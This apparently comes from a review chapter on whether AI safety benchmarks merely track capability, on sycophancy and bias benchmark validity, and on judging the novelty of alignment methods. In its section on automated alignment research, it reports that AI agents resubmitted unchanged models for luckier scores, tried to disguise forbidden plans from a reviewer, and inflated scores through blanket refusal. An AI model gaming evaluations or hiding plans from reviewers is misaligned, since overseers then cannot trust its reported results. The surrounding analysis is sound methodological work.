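The test starts with many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used PCA to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. That sum is the model's capability score. For the chat models it captured about 71% of the variation, so a single number summarised the 12 benchmarks fairly well.

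They then ran the safety benchmarks on the same models, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score. It is 1 if the two scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is an example with five invented models and only two capability benchmarks:

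| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.5 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 15 | −1.5 | 42 | 90 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 58 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 45 | 1.5 | 55 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 3.0 | 70 | 50 |

With two benchmarks that rise together, PCA weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the rescaled results, apart from a constant factor that does not affect the ranks. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.04 below in mathematics, which gives about −2.5. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

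1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*³ − *n*),

where *n* is the number of models. Truthfulness ranks the models as capability does, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance they add up to 26, and the correlation is −0.3.

A developer who replaced model C with model E would raise truthfulness from 58 to 70 without doing any safety work. But five models are too few to show that truthfulness and capability are related. If they were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.9 would still occur by chance once in 24 times. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is much better, but eight of them were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the 26 were not all independent cases.

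### Which benchmarks tracked capability

The results varied widely between areas, and sometimes within one:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising models on hard tasks | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
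| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Model-written questions | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. That fraction depends on which benchmarks they included and how they defined "closely tied," so it is a better description of their collection than of the field. They call the strongest cases possible jangles, meaning that two names may refer to the same property. For example, "truthfulness" may be another name for accuracy.

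Changing the scoring rule can change the result even when the questions stay the same. On TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.81 when models chose answers from a list, but 0.33 when they wrote their own and a judge scored only truth, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment. Requiring answers to be informative as well raised it to 0.73.

WMDP tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and its safety score rises as accuracy falls. Ren and colleagues regard it as safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse safety scores. But a correlation of −0.88 links the score to capability as closely as 0.88 would. Scaling up a model will not improve the score, but damaging the model will, so an unlearning paper that reports WMDP also needs to show that the model kept its other knowledge.

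### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation across models does not show how a particular method works. Suppose a team trains model B with a new method, and the model's truthfulness score rises from 42 to 55 while its knowledge and mathematics scores stay the same. Capability, as measured by those two tests, cannot explain the gain, even though the benchmark still correlates with capability at 0.9 across models.

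Ren and colleagues supply a good example of this themselves. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). For a model that always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, it equals

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

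The first term of the Brier score measures calibration, but the second depends only on accuracy. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that states 99% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.098. Ranking models by Brier score therefore mostly ranks them by accuracy, and across the chat models, Brier score and accuracy correlated at 0.96. But if a method teaches the overconfident model to state 90%, its score improves to 0.09 entirely because of better calibration. The Brier score is thus useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, but misleading for comparing calibration across models.

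Ren and colleagues answer that a norm of holding the model constant is too weak to rely on. In research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images, early metrics corrected for general capability, but later work drifted away from them. This is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it is not evidence against a paper that did hold the model constant.

The other objection is that some safety properties require capability. A model that does not know two drugs interact cannot warn a patient about them, and an agent that loses track of a long log will not notice an attack in it. A benchmark for either skill should therefore correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that scale does not solve, since larger models will improve on the others anyway. This advice is sensible as long as the correlation persists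 in later models, which the test cannot guarantee.

### Newer models

The strongest chat model in the main analysis was Mixtral 8x22B, which is now far behind the best models. Published evaluations often use old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The median paper used models 10.45 points below the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was 3.52 points among papers that gave their testing dates, so the size of the lag is uncertain.

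Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out the best newer check on safety benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after removing those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They then correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks instead of computing one capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group. The relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

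One of their cases is BBQ, which is often the only bias result developers report. It describes short scenes, such as a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest that much of this comes from BBQ's other questions, whose answers are clear from the text. They found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for those questions and −0.37 for the ambiguous ones.

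The relationship between capability and safety scores is less settled for agents, which act through tools instead of only answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge exams. Capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models. Across 40 models the figure was −0.16, and the difference could be due to chance. Small samples repeatedly misled them. For example, two safety benchmarks correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at 0.02 across 18.

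Newer versions of a model are not reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four, by as much as 22.8 percentage points. Successive models differ in more than capability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, but it is evidence against relying on the next model to fix the problem.

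### One label, different behaviour

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for, such as honesty or bias. This property is called the construct. Psychologists have checked for construct validity since the 1950s by comparing tests. Two tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). The capability-correlation test checks discriminant validity.

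Benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, fail the first check. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which evaluates an automated detector of alignment failures, describes an item from SycophancyEval about the band Dogstar. The user suggests Keanu Reeves, and the model wrongly corrects this to Will Smith. The benchmark counts the reply as sycophantic because it is wrong, although the model contradicted the user. On this part of SycophancyEval, the detector's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Giving the detector the correct answers raised its AUROC to 0.94, which is strong evidence that the labels record correctness.

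ELEPHANT, another sycophancy benchmark, scores whether a reply protects the user's self-image too much. A blunt wrong answer can fail SycophancyEval and pass ELEPHANT, while a correct but flattering answer can do the reverse. Using one name for two behaviours in this way is a jingle error. If one paper reports a large drop in "sycophancy" on SycophancyEval and another reports a large drop on ELEPHANT, their methods may have nothing in common.

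A third benchmark, SYCON-Bench, measures how readily a model changes its position when a user pushes back. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, tested it on scenarios where the user's correction was justified. Of the 25 changes of position, 14 were correct updates. A method that only made a model more stubborn would improve its SYCON-Bench score.

Jingles also occur outside sycophancy. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for bias, and for detecting unsafe content. Within each category, the benchmarks often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. They do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that need not correlate. But a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which part a method improved.

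How a benchmark collects and scores answers also affects its results. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved measured safety by 5 to 20 points. Success on two benchmarks that both use a language-model judge is therefore weaker evidence for a method than it appears, because the method may just produce answers that such judges favor.

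Averaging tests that share a label can hide the fact that they measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026) separates "safety" tests that check whether a model refuses harmful requests from tests based on content-moderation classifiers. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family were 98–99% safe on the refusal tests but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests, so an average of the two would describe neither behaviour. The moderation score was low partly because refusals contain little for the classifier to flag.

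### Two reviews of the benchmarks

Two reviews in 2026 looked at how safety benchmarks are built. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences, along with preprints. They looked for titles and abstracts that combined "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment", then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant papers. They coded the rest in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped revealing new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. A second member of the team checked each coding decision. Their main counts were:

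| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges in isolation | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |

Stopping when nothing new appears is a good way to find the range of practices but a poor way to estimate how common each one is. Yu and colleagues call the counts indicative.

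A model's pass rate on a safety benchmark can be a poor measure of harm because it doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests for sexual content (80.6%) and requests involving violence or extremism (84.8%). In a large collection of real conversations, however, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives failures on about 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries, nearly a tenfold difference. This estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, and it ignores how serious each failure is.

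*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It lists each benchmark with details such as language, size and licence, and each metric with its formula and any departure from standard usage. Of the benchmarks, 165 were only in English and 137 had stale code repositories. The samples in the two reviews probably overlap, so their counts are not independent.

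The metric sheet is the more useful part for judging a method. It lists three different measures called "safety score", one for withholding secret information, one for safety tailored to the individual user and one for medical safety. "Accuracy" and "attack success rate" also refer to different measures. Solanke gives these as examples and has not yet counted how many metrics have this problem.

### What an audit can establish about a method

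An audit can remove the support for a result without showing that the method fails. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines two quantities: precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

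F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A method that raises F1 on R-Judge may have taught the model to recognise danger, or only to label more records unsafe. The audit shows that F1 alone cannot distinguish these two effects. The share of safe records the model recognises would help to distinguish them, and it can be calculated from existing results.

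A low correlation with capability does not validate a benchmark either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a method could improve the score by making an agent less competent. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but it also recognised the fewest safe records on R-Judge, only 4%. After adjusting for knowledge, however, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test. This is some evidence that it measures willingness to help with harmful requests, but not that it measures safety in general.

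Researchers need an experiment on a particular method to find out whether it works through capability. They can train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one with the same amount of ordinary data, and run capability tests on both. Suppose the method raises the truthfulness score by 12 points. If ordinary training raises it by 11, the method adds little beyond ordinary training. If ordinary training raises it by only 2, and the two copies do equally well on the capability tests, most of the method's gain comes from something other than general capability, even if the benchmark correlates with capability at 0.9. A second benchmark for the same property, in a different format, helps catch methods that improve scores on only one benchmark.

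## Counting repeated ideas and searching for them automatically

There is no known estimate of how often new alignment methods repeat earlier ones across the field as a whole. The closest evidence concerns methods that AI agents proposed in an August 2026 study.

### What 1,601 proposals had in common

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, such as sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five other agents did research in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, a research agent read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method and described it in a short paper with at least five references. The agent then trained a small model for about half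 an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. For comparison, Chen and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures.

For every failure, one training method dominated among the agents, though it wasn't always the same one. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

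These percentages are not repeat rates. A family of methods is much broader than any of the four grades of equivalence, and two methods in the same family can differ in their training data, which may be the whole contribution. One sample paper from the study describes "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO", which uses exactly the DPO loss, and the paper cites Rafailov and colleagues for it. The proposed novelty is in the preference pairs, where the user challenges the model's first answer and training favours a reply that stands by the answer over one that gives in. The paper credits the old method it reuses, so this isn't relabeling.

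The winning method for deception is harder to classify. It uses the ordinary next-token loss on the model's own answers, although its name, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", suggests a new component inside the network. Its distinctive part is again the data, which pairs prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model learns to correct the false statement and continue from the true one.

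The best human idea for deception was also, at its core, to train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. Both papers cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues on this kind of consistency training. A part-by-part comparison would therefore show an old objective, partly new data and a new name. Whether the method is a repeat depends on whether the data count as one of its working parts.

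The proposals weren't independent either. The agents ran on the same model, read the same survey and could extend one another's code, so the 98% is more like one team sticking with an idea than many researchers reaching it separately. It is weak evidence of how often human teams would converge.

The clustering occurred even when teams started from varied ideas. In a test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave some teams one human idea to start from and others five different ones. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured diversity as entropy, which is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and those with one at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, both were near 0.4 bits, the entropy of a search with 92% of its methods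 in one family and 8% in another.

The study does count one kind of exact repeat. A monitor found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. These make up 1.6% of all proposals, but they repeat the agents' own work rather than the literature.

### How the novelty scores work

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure how new the ideas were by having a language model search the web for earlier work instead of relying on memory. The model had to name the papers it compared each idea with, and before giving a high score it had to search for a precedent that would undercut the idea. It scored only the core of the method (the training signal, the objective and the way of building the data). Complexity, a new application, good results and standard components such as DPO earned no credit.

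The judge then gave two scores from 1 to 100. Dissimilarity measures how far the idea is from published methods. A score of 20 or less means a paper already describes essentially the same technique, and 21 to 40 means the idea is a close variant. A score of 41 to 60 means the idea is related to known methods but has a substantial component or combination that no single earlier method contains. Surprise measures how unpredictable the idea would have been to a researcher who knew the literature. Here 21 to 40 means an obvious combination, and 41 to 60 means a sensible adaptation that isn't immediately obvious.

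Three Claude models judged each idea twice, and Chen and colleagues averaged the six judgments. They compared the human ideas with a random sample of the agents' ideas for the same failures, and with the agents' winning methods:

| Group | Number of ideas | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 30 | 45 | 42 |
| Agents, typical ideas | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Agents, winning methods | 7 | 42 | 36 |

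On these scores, the agents' typical idea was a close variant of published work and an obvious combination of known parts. The human ideas scored somewhat higher, barely reaching the next band on both scales. The share of ideas with a dissimilarity of 20 or less would be useful for estimating a repeat rate, but Chen and colleagues report averages instead. An average of 37 is compatible with several exact repeats or none.

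Averaging can also hide a precedent that a judge has found. Suppose an identical method turns up in only one of the six judgments, so that judgment's score is 15 and the other five are 45. The average is 40, so the idea is rated only a close variant. For a search, the lowest score is more informative than the average, provided someone reads the paper it is based on.

The judges may also miss precedents because web search works poorly when the earlier paper uses different terms, and it can't find unpublished work. All three judges and the agents were Claude models, so they may share gaps in their knowledge of the literature, which could make an old idea look new to all of them. Using Claude models as judges could also have lowered the agents' scores, since a Claude model may find another Claude model's first idea obvious. The description of the scoring procedure mentions no check against human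 judgments, so the size and direction of these errors are unknown.

### Selecting for novelty and testing on one benchmark

In two more runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if a judge gave it a surprise score above 60. The winning method's surprise score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas for these failures scored 36 and 41.

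The filter did not reduce performance on the benchmarks. For sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the filter, and 23% without it. For power seeking, it closed 41% in both cases. In a separate audit, another model invented new scenarios and held conversations with the trained model. The more novel method, found with the filter, was much safer on power seeking than the best method found without it, but on sycophancy it was worse than that method and barely better than no training. There was only one filtered run per failure, so these differences could be due to chance.

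The higher novelty scores may partly reflect unfamiliar wording rather than new mechanisms. An agent could resubmit a rejected proposal as often as it liked, so the filter selected for descriptions that its model found surprising. Agents therefore had an incentive to reword their proposals, and in eight of the 39 cheating cases they had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The filter model was also one of the three judges in the main novelty comparison. A better test would give the finished methods, with the names removed, to people who know the field.

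A high benchmark score can be as misleading as a high novelty score. In the main runs, agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. To find out whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, using a single benchmark. The measure was again the share of the gap closed,

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

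so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes 50%. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was tuned on. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, which means that it made the model worse on one and hardly changed it on the other.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team tuning on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When they ran each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks it had not been tuned on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Agents could also raise their scores by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

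If the first team had published its prompt-injection method with only the benchmark it used, readers would have seen a new name and a gain of 70.9%, but could not have told from that result that the gain was specific to one test. By contrast, when agents had to improve several benchmarks together, the top method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures.

### Finding a source that has been renamed

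An automatic search for precedents usually retrieves earlier papers that might match an idea, then compares them with it to decide whether any does. Si and colleagues built such a check into a system that writes research proposals. A language model turns the proposal into queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and uses the results to write better queries. It stops searching after ten rounds or 100 papers, picks the ten most relevant papers and compares each with the proposal. The check rejects only about 1% of proposals.

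The true share of repeats appears to be much higher. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents on language processing and machine learning, all written by language models, and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents with Si and colleagues' system, and the other 14 were examples that developers had published to demonstrate their own systems. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers part by part, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers.

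Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Another six had such scores, but the source authors didn't reply. Including those six would bring the total to 36%. None of these documents credited its source. Gupta and Pruthi call them plagiarised, but "relabeled" is safer, since it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to copy knowingly or recklessly.

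Asking the source authors was a useful safeguard. They replied about 18 documents that the experts had first scored 4 or 5, and six of those scores dropped to 3 or lower. Experts told to expect copying evidently find some that isn't there. The source authors are biased too, because people readily recognise their own ideas in other people's work.

Even if the documents had been a random sample, 12 out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. The study also lacks a baseline. The experts did not examine human-written papers under the same instructions, so we can't tell whether 24% is higher than the rate for those papers.

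One of the confirmed cases shows why retrieval is difficult. A proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" estimates how confident a language model should be in its answers. Each step corresponds to a step in a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who agreed with the assessment. But the proposal uses the term "resonance graph" where the paper uses "weighted adjacency matrix". Both terms describe a record of how strongly each pair of items is connected. A keyword search ranks papers by the words they share with the query, so the phrase "weighted adjacency matrix" does not help Lin and colleagues' paper rank in a search for "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study also missed the match.

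Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, even if they use different words. OpenScholar combines embeddings with keyword search over 45 million papers. When Gupta and Pruthi gave it the 12 confirmed documents, it suggested the real source for only one. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector that looks for matching text, found none of the sources.

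To measure retrieval and comparison separately, they had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. They then tested how many of the copies two language models could detect:

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only what it remembered | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source paper, GPT-4o and Claude each recognised almost nine copies in ten. When it had to search for the source, GPT-4o caught 68.5%, which suggests that it retrieved the right paper about 77% of the time (0.685 / 0.890), compared with about 58% for Claude. Retrieval was therefore the weaker stage for both models. OpenScholar and Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on.

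Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the percentages are hit rates and don't measure false alarms. A program that labeled every proposal "copied" would score 100%. The models date from 2024, and current ones may search far better. But each disguised proposal had a single source, which makes it easier to trace than a method assembled from several papers.

A researcher can get better search results by first translating a method into ordinary terms, much as critics of nature-themed algorithms removed the metaphors. For the proposal above, the researcher would search for ways to estimate uncertainty from the similarities between a model's answers. Comparing what algorithms do when they run, as Fister and colleagues did with search paths, doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it requires working code and an older algorithm to compare with.

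### Can language models judge novelty?

Comparison is also harder than Gupta and Pruthi's test suggests when the goal is to judge how new an idea is rather than whether it copies a particular paper. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They kept papers whose reviewers had largely agreed about novelty and converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). They gave seven language models a summary of each idea, with the titles and abstracts of papers the submission cited, and asked each model for a score and a justification.

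The test set had 277 ideas, 15 of them with a score of 1. No model identified any of the 15. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, meaning that an idea was at least somewhat new. The best model, GPT-5, had an F1 of 17.2 out of 100, averaged over the five possible scores.

This result looks even worse next to simple baselines. Choosing scores at random would give an average F1 of about 18. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, whereas a program that always answered 3 would be off by only 0.86. The models' justifications were much better than their scores, since GPT-5's covered about 90% of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model's novelty score is right.

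The benchmark also leaves out the cases that matter most for relabeling. Schopf and Färber removed ideas if the reviewers' reasons could not be traced to the idea itself or to the papers it cited. This kept the task fair, because the models had no other information. But when a reviewer recognises an old method that the paper didn't cite, the reason comes from neither source, so the filter would normally exclude the idea.

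*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' assessments of novelty with reviewers' assessments for 1,684 papers from a 2023 language-processing conference. It gives the models the sentences in which each paper claims novelty. It concludes that current models have a limited understanding of novelty, and that models trained specifically to write reviews often fail to follow instructions.

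Their measures mainly test how closely a model's reviews resemble human ones. "Correctness", for example, compares the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments in each. If reviewers' comments are 60% positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and a model's are 80%, 10% and 10%, the model scores 0.8, even if it praises the only part of the paper that isn't new. The models also had no earlier papers to consult, so they could judge only how new the claims sounded.

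Neither benchmark includes retrieval, and the strongest models in both are about a year old. Their results therefore can't be applied directly to the judges in the automated-researcher study, which were newer and could search the web. The results are still a good reason to have people check a sample of scores from such judges. *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) reports that language models struggle to judge novelty on their own, and proposes combining them with what human reviewers have written.

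### Searching for jangle errors in psychology

Psychologists have tried to automate a similar search, with the advantage that the parts of a questionnaire are all written out in its text. In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) analysed 459 personality scales from a public collection. A scale is a set of statements that people rate, such as "I finish what I start", with a label for the trait it is supposed to measure. They computed an embedding for every statement, averaged the embeddings within each scale, and embedded the labels separately. Two scales with very similar statements but very different labels are a possible jangle, and two with similar labels but dissimilar statements are a possible jingle.

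Deciding what counts as "very similar" requires a threshold. Wulff and Mata reasoned that the scales measure at most about 100 distinct traits. With 100 equally common traits, one random pair of scales in 100 would measure the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1% of pairs as the same. Similarly, they assumed at least five traits and treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. These thresholds produced 164 possible jangles and 340 possible jingles.

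They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, and the count depends heavily on them. Assuming 50 traits instead of 100 would double the number of pairs treated as the same before anyone looked at a questionnaire. The 164 pairs are a useful list for experts to examine, but they don't show how common jangles are.

Many of the jangles were also fairly easy to find. The paired scales shared an average of 3.8 statements, and only seven of the 164 pairs shared none. Searching for identical statements would have found nearly all of these pairs, but also thousands that the embeddings did not flag. The seven pairs without shared statements are the closest equivalent to a method described in entirely new words.

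The error rates that Wulff and Mata report are for a different task, predicting how strongly people's answers on two scales correlate. For statements that the model had not seen in training, the predicted and observed correlations between scales correlated at 0.63 on average, with a typical error of 0.12 to 0.14. For statements it had seen, the correlation was 0.92. Embeddings therefore contain information about which scales go together. But the main results include no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the flagged pairs, so we don't know how many are real jangles or how many the method missed.

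Even the correlations may make embeddings look better than they are. *What are we really measuring?* argues that the wording of questionnaire items can shape the pattern of answers independently of any psychological trait. If so, embeddings may predict people's answers partly because both depend on the wording.

In a later article, *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata suggest that editors and funders could use semantic similarity to assess whether a proposed trait is new. They also warn that similar descriptions can refer to different things, such as self-reported stress and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Alignment methods have the same problem. A verbal summary of DPO would fit IPO almost equally well, although the two have different optima. Embeddings can suggest which papers to compare, but the comparison has to use the formulas or the code.

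### From flags to a rate

Suppose someone runs a good checker on 1,000 alignment papers, 100 of which are repeats. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of the repeats and misses 20. Its specificity is 90%, so it clears 810 of the 900 original papers and wrongly flags the other 90. Only 80 of the 170 flagged papers, or 47%, are repeats, so a flag alone doesn't prove that a paper repeats earlier work.

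The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of papers that really are repeats. With the same checker and 1,000 papers:

| Papers that are repeats | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

The share of papers flagged is not the repeat rate either. In the 10% example, the checker flags 17%. If its error rates are known, the true share can be recovered:

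(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%

This correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the studies of automated search lack. If the rate were really 5%, the same 170 flags would imply that 16% of the papers were repeats, but if it were 15%, they would imply only 3%.

To estimate how often alignment papers repeat earlier ideas, experts would have to check the flagged papers and some of the 830 papers the program had cleared, without knowing which were which. The cleared papers need checking because they include the 20 repeats the program missed.

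## Review rules and reporting standards

Most of the faults described so far were found after publication, sometimes many years later. Reviewers could have caught many of them by asking the right questions, and some journals and conferences now have rules requiring them to ask these questions. Optimisation researchers have been trying such rules the longest.

### The open letter on metaphors

The Journal of Heuristics published a policy on metaphor-based papers in 2015, and the journal Swarm Intelligence did so in 2016. Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues (2021), in *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action*, asked every editor-in-chief in the field to do the same. More than 90 researchers signed this open letter, including Sörensen and Lones. Its model policy would have journals refuse any "novel" metaphor-based metaheuristic unless the authors meet four conditions:

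1. They describe the method in "normal, standard optimization terminology".
2. They show that it adds useful and novel concepts.
3. They justify the metaphor "on a sound, scientific basis".
4. They compare it fairly with the best current methods.

The first condition takes the least effort to enforce, because an editor can check the vocabulary in minutes. It also makes relabeling much easier to spot. A reviewer who knew evolution strategies would probably have recognised harmony search without its musical terms. The second condition requires a literature search and some judgement, and reviewers could easily disagree over a case like the firefly algorithm.

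The fourth condition deals with weak validation. Aranha and colleagues complain that researchers run a new algorithm on a recent computer and compare it with results from older machines, or test it only against other versions of itself.

The third condition is the least useful. Aranha and colleagues included it because an algorithm's metaphor, mathematics and code are sometimes almost completely different from one another. But a careful metaphor does not guarantee a new algorithm. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues give the example of biogeography-based optimisation, whose creators later showed that it generalises an existing kind of genetic algorithm. An algorithm with a silly metaphor could still have a new mechanism.

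### Why the papers kept coming

Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, who had all helped write the letter, conceded in 2026 that it had not reversed the trend. They blamed pressure to publish work that looks new. The letter did nothing to change that pressure, and each journal could decide whether to adopt the policy.

Rules of this kind have little effect if only a few journals enforce them. If a journal without the policy accepts one such paper in five, a team that tries up to five journals has a 67% chance of acceptance (1 − 0.8⁵). The chance is still 49% if two of the five adopt the policy and always refuse, and it falls to 20% only if four do. A team that knows which journals have the policy can replace them with others that don't, which brings the chance back to 67%.

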